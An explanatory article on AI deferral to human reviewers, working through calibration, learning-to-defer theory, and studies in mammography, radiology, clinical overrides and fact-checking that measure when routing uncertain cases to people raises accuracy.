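# Whether AI systems should still hand uncertain cases to people once they outperform them

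## Deferral, and what it means for AI to exceed human competence

Under deferral, an AI system answers the cases where its confidence is high. It withholds its answer on the rest and passes them to a person, called the reviewer, whose answer is used instead. The cases passed to reviewers are called the deferred set.

Deferral raises accuracy only if reviewers do better than the system on the deferred cases. Designers could once assume they would, because systems were much weaker than the specialists who reviewed their cases. That assumption fails more often as systems improve, which raises the question of whether a system should still hand uncertain cases to people once it outperforms them. The system can also use more computation on an uncertain case, for instance by working the problem many times and comparing the results. Alternatively, someone can check the answer by an independent procedure,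 such as a proof checker or a laboratory experiment, or split the question into smaller ones that people can judge.

### An example from breast-cancer screening

In screening programmes, radiologists look at mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide which women need further tests. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral on records from the German programme. Their neural network scored how suspicious each exam looked. The simulation kept the network's verdict of "normal" for scores below a lower cut-off and "suspicious" for scores above an upper one. For scores in between, it used the verdict a radiologist had given at the time.

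On exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the network alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist. It was also slightly worse at clearing healthy women. Yet the two together found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist did alone, with fewer false alarms, and the network correctly cleared 63% of exams with no human reading. Adding the network improved the results despite its lower overall accuracy because it was more accurate than radiologists on the exams where its confidence was high.

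The result comes from old records, and Vara, which funded the study, employed several of its authors. The data included only cancers that screening had detected, so the network could not be credited with finding a tumour that the radiologists had missed. Any claim that a machine is better or worse than people depends on how the correct answers were determined, and in this study people partly determined them.

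### Confidence, threshold, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number attached to an answer, and ideally it equals the probability that the answer is right. Systems calculate it in different ways. Leibig and colleagues treated an extreme suspicion score as a sign of confidence. A Dutch screening model, described in The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, gives each exam a probability of malignancy and a separate measure of how uncertain that reading is. A common method for language models is to ask the same question many times. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model from Google DeepMind check the same factual sentence 50 times and threw out the badly formatted attempts. They took the most common verdict as the answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the confidence.

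A case goes to the reviewer when confidence is at or below a threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs at 0.62, which sent 280 of 1,918 sentences to people.

A model can have low confidence for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a person could help. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot determine the right answer from its inputs, either because they do not contain enough information or because the model is too simple. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. A reviewer with wider experience may handle a novel case well. But if a medical image does not contain enough information for a diagnosis, a reviewer who has only that image will probably do no better than the model, while one who can examine the patient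 might.

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of a confidence score that are easy to confuse. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

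Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets seven right. The table gives three confidence scores that might accompany those same ten answers.

| Case | Model's answer | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 40% | 99% |
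| 7 | right | 70% | 40% | 99% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 95% |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral, because any threshold sends the reviewer either all ten cases or none. Its AUROC is 0.5. Score B is also calibrated, since all five answers at 100% are right and two of the five at 40% are. A threshold of 50% sends the reviewer all three errors and two correct answers, and the AUROC is 0.86. Score C is badly calibrated, because every answer at 95% is wrong, but its AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 97% sends the reviewer only the three errors.

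So deferral first needs discrimination. Calibration matters for deciding whether asking a reviewer would help. If a model reports 40% confidence on its doubtful cases and a reviewer gets 60% of them right, deferring improves accuracy if the model is in fact right 40% of the time, but reduces it if the model is right 80% of the time.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the trade-off between errors and refusals to answer. To derive Chow's rule, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of *c*. If the machine's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − *p* is no more than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty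 for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer whenever its best answer is at least 80% likely to be right.

The cost *c* is the same for every case, whatever happens to it afterwards. That did little harm in applications such as reading hand-printed forms, where a clerk who could read handwriting well typed in the characters the machine had rejected.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant penalty for passing on a case with the reviewer's own expected loss on that case. They called this "learning to defer" and proved that the older method is the special case in which the reviewer's loss never varies. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and has learned that it does badly on the kind without pigment. The older rule passes such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should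 answer despite its low confidence. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the optimal rule in general is to pass on a case only when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also gave a way to train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can focus on the cases the expert finds hard.

This mathematics doesn't require a good reviewer, since the optimal rule never defers if the reviewer is worse on every case. The assumption that the reviewer is worth asking comes from the problems researchers chose to study. Madras and colleagues allowed for biased or inconsistent reviewers, but assumed they had information the model lacked. Mozannar and Sontag mention that neural networks could already outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and they describe deferral there as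 "an intermediate step to automating this task". In more recent work by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), the expert that receives a case may be a human specialist or a larger, more expensive model, and the same equations cover both.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) notes that in learning to defer, either the model or the person answers, but not both. In other designs, the model only advises and the person always decides, so the result also depends on how well people use the advice.

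### Four things that "better than people" can mean

The statement that an AI system exceeds human competence at a task can make any of four claims:

1. The system is more accurate than people on average, over all cases.
2. It is more accurate than people on the deferred set.
3. It is more accurate than people on every kind of case that anyone can identify in advance.
4. A person's answer adds no information to the system's.

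Published comparisons usually measure only average accuracy. The case for deferral depends on the other three claims.

An AI can be more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the deferred cases. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. On the 280 deferred sentences, however, the AI was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Someone who compared only overall accuracy would have had reason to leave people out.

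Even a system that outperforms people on the cases it defers may do worse than them on others, because a confidence threshold is only one way of choosing cases. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for another way by comparing three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the two groups' performance was statistically indistinguishable. But on the 148 patients (29.6% of the sample) for whom all eight algorithms answered "yes", every radiologist scored higher than every algorithm. The algorithms' output alone was enough to identify these patients beforehand.

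Whether the radiologists did better than the algorithms on these patients depends on the measure, and on how one weighs a false alarm against a missed case. Alur and colleagues used a correlation coefficient, which gives zero to any method that returns the same answer for everybody. The rates they report imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms, which answered "yes" for everyone, were right 106 times. The rates also imply that two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third 97 times. The radiologists recognised between 8 and 20 of the 42 patients without the condition, but missed some who had it. The algorithms recognised none of the 42 and missed no one who had the condition.

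The fourth claim concerns whether an expert's judgment contains information that the algorithm's does not. The radiologists' readings plainly contained such information, even where swapping one for the other gained nothing. The claim holds if, given the data available to the algorithm, the expert's answer is independent of the outcome. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They paired emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding whose recorded data were nearly identical, then randomly swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. If the doctors used nothing beyond the record, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones, but the real ones fitted better. The doctors presumably noticed things about their patients that nobody had entered in the record, even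 though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than they were.

What a person adds can also be measured. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the amount by which the best possible use of it reduces expected loss. If *v*(A) is the value of the AI's signal, *v*(H) the value of the person's, and *v*(A, H) the value of the two together, they define the AI's marginal value to a person as *v*(A, H) − *v*(H). Exchanging the roles gives the person's marginal value to the AI, *v*(A, H) − *v*(A).

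A benchmark score is evidence about *v*(A) but not about either difference. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its value alone can be anything from zero upwards. The ratio is near zero when both parties draw on the same evidence. It can be very large for a rare disease, when neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis would justify treatment alone but the two together would. There are few measurements of both what AI adds to human decisions and what humans add to AI. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that several image-recognition models all added information to human decisions, and that the human decisions added information to every model.

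If a person's answer adds no information, and the system makes full use of its own data, then deferral cannot help on any kind of case. Deferral can also fail to help when the person does have useful information, because the person may still be less accurate than the system on every kind of case. Deferring then replaces the system's answer with a less accurate one. Benefiting from the person's information requires a method that combines both answers.

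### Producing an answer, judging one and having the right to decide

All four claims concern who produces better answers, but judging an answer is a separate skill from producing one. Anyone who can multiply can check the factors of a large number, even if they could never have found them. In deferral, the model withholds its answer and the reviewer has to produce one, so a reviewer who fails might still have been able to judge the model's answer if they had seen it. Sometimes the two skills are the same, as in the study by Jain and colleagues, where raters only had to say whether a sentence was true.

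Greater accuracy does not give an AI system the right to decide. A patient who refuses an operation is exercising that right, not making a worse forecast than the surgeon. Jain and colleagues observe that "humans are definitionally more accurate" than any machine on questions about what people want. Alur, Raghavan and Shah caution that a human decision-maker may be needed for accountability even where the algorithm predicts better.

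*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that separates using a person's help from handing over authority. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and the pair won when either figure reached the target. Each turn, the model could move its own figure, give the person the move with a recommended direction, or give the person the move with no recommendation. Three of the four models could solve such mazes almost perfectly alone. They gave the person the opening move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games when the person stood closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. The fourth, Command R, solved 22% of mazes alone and gave away most of its moves wherever the two figures stood. How often a system turns to people is therefore a poor guide to how well it uses them. The human players were four of the paper's authors and the mazes measured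 only five squares by five, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. But across all 480 games, whenever a model gave the person the opening move, it also recommended a direction.

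## When passing a case to a person raises accuracy

### The accuracy formula

Deferral changes the answers only on the deferred set, so its effect on accuracy depends on what happens there. Let *d* be the share of cases that the system defers, *m* the model's accuracy on those cases and *h* the reviewer's. Let *k* be the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Alone, the model gets a share (1 − *d*) × *k* + *d* × *m* of all cases right. With deferral, *h* takes the place of *m* and nothing else changes, so:

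combined accuracy = model accuracy + *d* × (*h* − *m*)

The reviewer's accuracy over all cases does not appear in the formula, which explains how the human raters in the study by Jain and colleagues could be less accurate than the AI overall and still raise accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and always defers the 100 on which its confidence is lowest. A reviewer gets 70 of them right. Over time, developers replace the model with better ones.

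| Model | *m* | *h* | *h* − *m* | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 | +1.5 points |
| First replacement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | none |
| Second replacement | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.15 | −1.5 points |

Suppose also that all three models get 95% of the other 900 cases right. On their own they reach 91.0%, 92.5% and 94.0% accuracy. With deferral they all reach 92.5%, because the reviewer's 70 right answers replace the model's answers on the deferred cases. An organisation that records only the combined accuracy can't tell when deferral has become harmful, because the figure stays at 92.5%. To find out, it also has to keep and score the model's discarded answers.

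This example keeps the share of deferred cases fixed. A designer might instead fix the confidence threshold and defer, for example, every case below 70%. If the model is calibrated, *m* then stays below 0.70 even as the model improves, and *d* shrinks instead. Deferral still helps as long as *h* stays above *m*, but the remaining deferred cases are hard even for a much better model, and reviewers may find them harder than the earlier ones.

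Reviews also take time and money. Let *r* be the cost of one review as a fraction of the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. The net benefit per case is *d* × (*h* − *m* − *r*). If a right answer is worth $100 more than a wrong one and a review costs $10, *r* is 0.10. At *m* = 0.55, the hundred reviews cost $1,000 and produce 15 extra right answers, worth $1,500. At *m* = 0.65, the same reviews produce only five extra right answers, worth $500, so deferral loses money even though the reviewer is still more accurate than the model.

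### Low confidence and the reviewer's accuracy

A low confidence score is evidence that the model is less likely to be right about a case, but not of how well a person would do. A blurred scan that leaves the model unsure may leave a radiologist just as unsure. A confidence threshold treats that scan the same way as a case that confuses the model because of a gap in its training data, even though the second case may be easy for a person.

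*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats deferral as a question of how to divide work between an algorithm and people. A good division requires estimating, for each case, how likely the algorithm is to err and how likely the human is to err. The human's probability of error also depends on the person's effort. If the system takes over the routine cases, reviewers have more time for each remaining one, so the designer has partial control over how likely they are to err.

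The formula applies to any fallback, human or not. *System Switch* (2026) reports experiments in which several fast models passed their least confident decisions to a slow reasoning model. For one fast model, passing on 30% of decisions raised accuracy from 56% to 75%. By the formula, the reasoning model must have been right about 63 percentage points more often than the fast model on those decisions. Another fast model, trained for the task, was more accurate than its fallback. Passing on its least confident decisions gave better results than passing on random ones, showing that its confidence tended to be lower on its weaker answers. But no rate of deferral beat the fast model alone, so comparing deferral only with random deferral would have wrongly suggested that it helped.

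### Why two calibrated parties can still do worse together

If the model's confidence gives no information about *h*, the reviewer's own confidence might. If both are calibrated and state how sure they are, it seems safe to follow the model when it is confident and the reviewer otherwise, or to follow whichever is more confident.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI each give a calibrated probability of "yes", and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer. They proved that unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the worse of the two on some collection of cases.

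The following invented example uses the method of their proof. The system keeps the model's answer when the model is at least 80% confident and otherwise uses the person's. A 25% probability of "yes" counts as 75% confidence in "no".

| Number of cases | Right answer | Model's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 80% | 25% | model | wrong |
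| 12 | yes | 80% | 100% | model | right |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 25% | model | right |
| 3 | no | 25% | 80% | person | wrong |
| 12 | yes | 100% | 80% | model | right |
| 1 | yes | 25% | 100% | person | right |

The model and the person are both calibrated. The model gives a probability of 80% on 15 cases, of which 12 are "yes", and 25% on four, of which one is "yes". The person's figures are the same. Either of them alone would make four errors in the 32 cases, but the system makes six with deferral. It defers four cases on which the model would have been right three times. The person is right on only one of them, despite being at least 80% confident on all four.

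The reason is that calibration holds only on average. When the model gives 80%, the answer is "yes" 80% of the time overall, but never in the cases where the person gives 25%. Given one party's probability, the other's may no longer match how often the answer is "yes". Following the more confident party also produces six errors here, and so does averaging the two probabilities.

The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because that party is then right whatever the other thinks. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. The guarantee does not hold at a probability of 95%, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so the exception is narrower in practice than in the theorem.

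The more useful solution is to collect data on how the model and the person perform together. Records of past cases like those in the table would show that when one gives 80% and the other gives 25%, the answer is always "no". A rule based on this pattern would get all 32 cases right. The model and the person had enough information between them to answer every question, but their confidence alone wasn't enough to work out how to combine it. Methods that learn when to defer use such records, which need to include the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the true outcome for each case. Each new model changes how the two perform together, so it requires new data.

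Combining judgments can also raise accuracy when their errors are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote among several people is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated. But Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that a person's errors will be independent of an algorithm's.

The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't estimate how often deferral backfires. It covers only rules that use only the two probabilities and not the case itself, and only questions with two possible answers, scored as right or wrong. Under squared error, which penalizes a forecast more the further it is from the truth, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the worse party. It is an open question whether a similar theorem holds for questions with many possible answers.

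### When the person sees the AI's estimate

Amin and colleagues model what happens when, unlike in plain deferral, the person sees the AI's estimate before deciding. The task is to estimate a number, with squared error as the loss. They describe each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so that a higher precision means a more accurate source. The model has four parameters:

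- τ0 is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand.
- τH is the precision of the person's own estimate.
- τA is the precision of the AI's estimate.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

A person who uses the AI's estimate ideally allows for the overlap. Amin and colleagues compare this person with one who treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own, a mistake people often make in experiments on combining evidence. The table gives the expected loss for τ0 = τH = 1 and λ = 0.1, where *T* stands for τ0 + τH + τA.

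| Who decides | Expected loss | τA = 4 | τA = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 / (τ0 + τH) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 1 / (τ0 + τA) | 0.200 | 0.111 |
| Person who treats the estimates as independent | 1 / *T* + 2λτA / *T*² | 0.189 | 0.116 |
| Ideal combiner | 1 / (τ0 + τH + τN) | 0.186 | 0.1106 |

In the last row, τN is the precision of the part of the AI's estimate that is new to the person. It equals (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH), which is 3.375 when τA is 4 and about 7.04 when τA is 8.

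Even the person who ignores the overlap does better than the weaker AI alone, but makes the result worse with the stronger AI. The switch happens at a τA of about 5.74.

Suppose the person's estimate rests on 100 equally informative pieces of evidence. An AI with a precision of 4 then has 400 pieces, including 40 that the person also has. Someone who combines the two estimates as if they were independent adds 60 new pieces to the AI's evidence but counts the shared 40 twice. If the AI has 800 pieces and shares 80 with the person, the same method adds only 20 new pieces and counts 80 twice, so the double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good.

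The ideal combiner never does worse than the AI alone, but its advantage shrinks as the AI's precision (τA) rises. It reduces the AI's loss by 7% at τA = 4 and by about 0.5% at τA = 8. If the overlap stayed at 0.1, an AI with τA = 10 would have all 100 of the person's pieces, and the combiner would have no advantage.

Greater overlap (λ) makes matters worse. If the person ignores the overlap (τ0 = τH = 1), a weak AI is harmful once λ exceeds 0.5. When λ exceeds 0.75, the pair never beats the better of the two working alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, AI will eventually do better alone at any level of overlap. They argue that λ stays roughly constant as an AI draws more evidence from the same pool, but that new sensors or a change in how people work could alter it.

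The person's modest contribution depends on seeing the AI's estimate, so these figures do not describe plain deferral. Handing a case over without that estimate would raise its expected loss from 0.200 or 0.111 to 0.500. A confidence threshold also could not select which cases to hand over, because the AI in this model is equally uncertain about all of them.

Even the ideal combiner uses only the two finished estimates, not the evidence behind them. If the person gave the AI the pieces of evidence it lacked, the pooled estimate would rest on 460 pieces with the weaker AI and 820 with the stronger. The loss would fall to 0.179 with the weaker AI and 0.109 with the stronger. For the stronger AI, that is an improvement of about 2% over the AI alone, about four times the improvement from the ideal combiner.

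### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Reviewers who are less accurate than the model overall may still know facts it lacks, as the emergency-room doctors apparently did. If the model is good enough, a person can do better only by knowing such facts. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains this by considering a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs. Such a model already chooses the answer most likely to be right given those inputs, so a person who sees only the same inputs can at best match it. Real models fall short of this, so people sometimes beat them using the same information, but that advantage shrinks as models improve.

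The reply is correct, but it supports asking people for what they know more than it supports deferral. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no facts. In a medical version, the two facts together determine which of four conditions a patient has. The model knows one fact from the patient's vital signs, and only the doctor knows the other, from the patient's account of past illnesses. Each fact alone leaves two conditions possible, so the model and the doctor are each right half the time, and accuracy stays at 50% whichever cases the system passes to the doctor. If the doctor instead tells the model the missing fact, the model gets every case right.

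The 50% limit assumes that the doctor guesses at random between the two remaining conditions. If the doctor instead always guessed a condition that goes with normal vital signs, the model could defer exactly when the vital signs were normal. Accuracy would then reach 75%, still well below the accuracy the fact itself would allow.

When the model asks a person for a fact, the accuracy formula replaces *h* with *g*, the model's accuracy after it receives that fact. The reviewer's accuracy may be far below the model's, but *g* should not be, because a well-trained model can ignore a fact that does not help. A question is worth asking whenever *g* − *m* exceeds the cost of asking it, however poor the person's own answer would have been.

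Pugnana and colleagues also work out that if people have time to help with at most a given share of cases, the system should ask about those where their information is expected to reduce the loss most. These are not necessarily the cases where the model is least confident, because it may be unsure for a reason that no available fact would resolve.

Their test on real images gave weaker results than the example. It used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined for four conditions by at least three physicians, and the task was to tell whether the patient was free of all four. A simulated expert gave a verdict drawn at random according to how many physicians had reported each condition. Giving the model this verdict as an input was no more accurate than deferral, where the verdict replaced the model's answer. Giving the model the share of physicians who had reported each condition raised accuracy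 up to about 5% above deferral.

This comparison gives asking an advantage, because the shares pool the opinions of several physicians, while deferral used a single simulated verdict. The combination beat both the simulated expert and the model alone only when the system asked about at least 95% of the images. The experiment supports asking for richer information, but it does not show a model that needs people only occasionally.

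### Shared errors

A person's information is easier to use if the person and the AI make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examined how different the mistakes must be for a forecaster to be sure that giving the AI's forecasts some weight will reduce squared error. The forecaster knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can compare them with the AI's, but does not know how well the AI's forecasts match the truth. A scientist is in this position when a language model predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run.

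The answer is yes if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are unrelated or negatively related to the person's. When the errors are positively related, the guarantee holds only if

γ < δ × (1 − *R*²)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the forecaster considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. *R*² is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's forecasts explain. The better the person's forecasts are, the less shared error there can be for the guarantee to hold.

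The proof uses squared error and assumes normally distributed errors, although Byun and Wilder extend the result for negatively related errors to a wider class of distributions. It also assumes that the forecaster knows everything except how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth. Most importantly, it compares the combination with the person alone, so a combination that passes the test may still be worse than the AI alone.

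The same inequality, however, applies when a designer knows an AI's record and is considering whether to add human judgment, with *R*² now describing the AI. If the AI explains 90% of the variation in the truth, the limit on shared error is a tenth of δ, and at 99% it is a hundredth. Shared error also falls as the AI's errors get smaller, but more slowly than the limit does, so the guarantee must eventually fail if the correlation between the AI's and the human's errors stays positive and constant.

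Data on outcomes can again solve this problem. Byun and Wilder prove that when the full relation between the forecasts and the truth is known, any signal with relevant new information can reduce the error.

Byun and Wilder also measured how closely human errors matched those of GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about data series and prediction markets, the correlation was 0.963. Some of this correlation was probably unavoidable, since an event nobody could foresee produces an error in both forecasts. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.216. They tried to make the model's errors differ more from people's by changing its instructions, such as by telling it to reason as a contrarian. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task produced a negative correlation. In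 that case, which involved the survey experiments, adding the AI's forecasts reduced the squared error of the best human-only forecast by about 6%.

### Correcting the AI's mistakes

For yes-or-no decisions, the condition for a successful combination is simpler. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a person who answers first, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision. They define "human correction" as the AI being wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the person against the AI. "Algorithmic correction" means that the person's first answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the AI instead.

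Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, their answer is the final decision. The combination is then more accurate than either alone if and only if both kinds of correction hold. If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction alone is necessary and sufficient.

The final decision differs from the AI's answer only when the person overrides the AI. With two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. This is the same accuracy formula, with the overridden cases as the deferred set and *h* equal to 1 − *m*.

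The argument holds however the person reasons and however the errors are distributed, but only when there are exactly two possible answers. With more than two, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The argument also describes a successful combination without showing how to achieve one.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies of clinicians who saw an AI's answer after giving their own. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of overrides in which the clinician was right.

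| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
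| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were better than the clinicians' own but worse than the AI's. The combination did better than either alone only in the three studies where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because five of the studies used a simulated AI and the largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from 12 images.

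Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts support a different explanation, that clinicians overrode the AI too often. In each of the four studies where the AI outperformed the clinicians, they kept their own answer in more than two thirds of disagreements.

The clinicians did have some sense of when to override the AI. In the bleeding study, they were right in 32% of all disagreements and in 39% of those where their answer prevailed. But when the AI is more accurate overall, a person who picks at random when to override it will be right less than half the time. The further ahead the AI is, the more selective the person has to be for overriding to raise accuracy.

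## Experiments that send a model's uncertain cases to people

Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study in which people beat the AI on its least confident answers, directed two more studies in 2026. These tested the same approach with newer models and many more kinds of question. In all three studies, paid reviewers and a language model answered the same questions separately, and the researchers used a routing rule to choose between the two answers to each question. Because they had both answers, they could also calculate how much they would have gained from a perfect rule.

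### Fact-checking, where routing worked

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users around the start of 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as the truth. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and give a verdict. The reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Prolific had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

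A single reviewer was right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five or six reviewers did better, and it beat the AI on the 280 deferred sentences but not overall. Using the vote on those sentences raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which matches the 1.6-point gain predicted by the accuracy formula.

The true gain may be a little smaller. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so luck probably helped, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The paper also gives two figures for the majority vote's accuracy over all the sentences, 80.6% and, in the appendix, 84.7%. Both are below the AI's accuracy.

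The 30 extra correct verdicts took 61 hours of reviewers' work, or about two hours each. Reviewers cast five or six votes on each of 280 sentences, about 1,540 ratings in all, at an average pace of 25 an hour. Using one reviewer per sentence would have taken much less time. In a second wave of the experiment, individual reviewers were right on 67.3% of the deferred sentences, enough for 19 extra correct verdicts from 280 ratings.

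### Evidence without a verdict

The second wave also tested whether the AI could help reviewers with the sentences it was unsure about. Of ten separate groups, one worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

Showing reviewers the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly worked. Reviewers given this help were right on 73.3% of the deferred sentences, six points more than the unaided group. They scored 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, against 71.3% for unaided reviewers, and did no worse than unaided reviewers where it was wrong. Reviewers who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided reviewers where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI's searches were evidently useful even though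 its verdicts on the deferred sentences were wrong four times in ten.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with more people to collect enough votes for a majority. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

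The third wave suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided reviewers, now more experienced, were individually right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences, up from 67.3%, a slightly larger gain than the evidence had given the earlier group. With these reviewers, overall accuracy with deferral was 90.3% without AI help and only slightly higher, 90.5%, with the AI's evidence. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it to 88.9%. Jain and colleagues separately tried paying a bonus for accuracy, which had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

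To keep deferral working, a designer can therefore try to raise the reviewer's accuracy, *h*, as well as monitor the model's. In this case, a few hours of practice raised reviewers' accuracy as much as AI assistance did. The practice also made the assistance redundant, so help that works for a group of reviewers may be useless or harmful to them a few months later.

### A wider range of questions

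In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result holds outside fact-checking. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets. Some required reading a long story, solving a logic puzzle or knowing graduate-level science, and others required judging whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Each question also received three to five answers from a pool of 420 human reviewers on Prolific, who could use the internet.

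Xu and colleagues dropped one dataset of short factual questions early because the model answered 98.3% of them correctly, so even a perfect routing rule could have raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points. They set their thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952.

On those 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the reviewers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. Three of those four were factual questions anyone could look up on the web.

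A gain that small could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues calculated that their study had a statistical power of 5.4%, meaning that if the true gain were 0.4 points, only 5.4% of such studies would produce a statistically significant result. About 5% would produce one even if there were no gain, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a 0.4-point gain from none.

The reviewers were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, a share known as the opportunity. An oracle router is a hypothetical selector that picks a right answer whenever the person or the model has one. It would have achieved a larger gain, the full 8.9 points.

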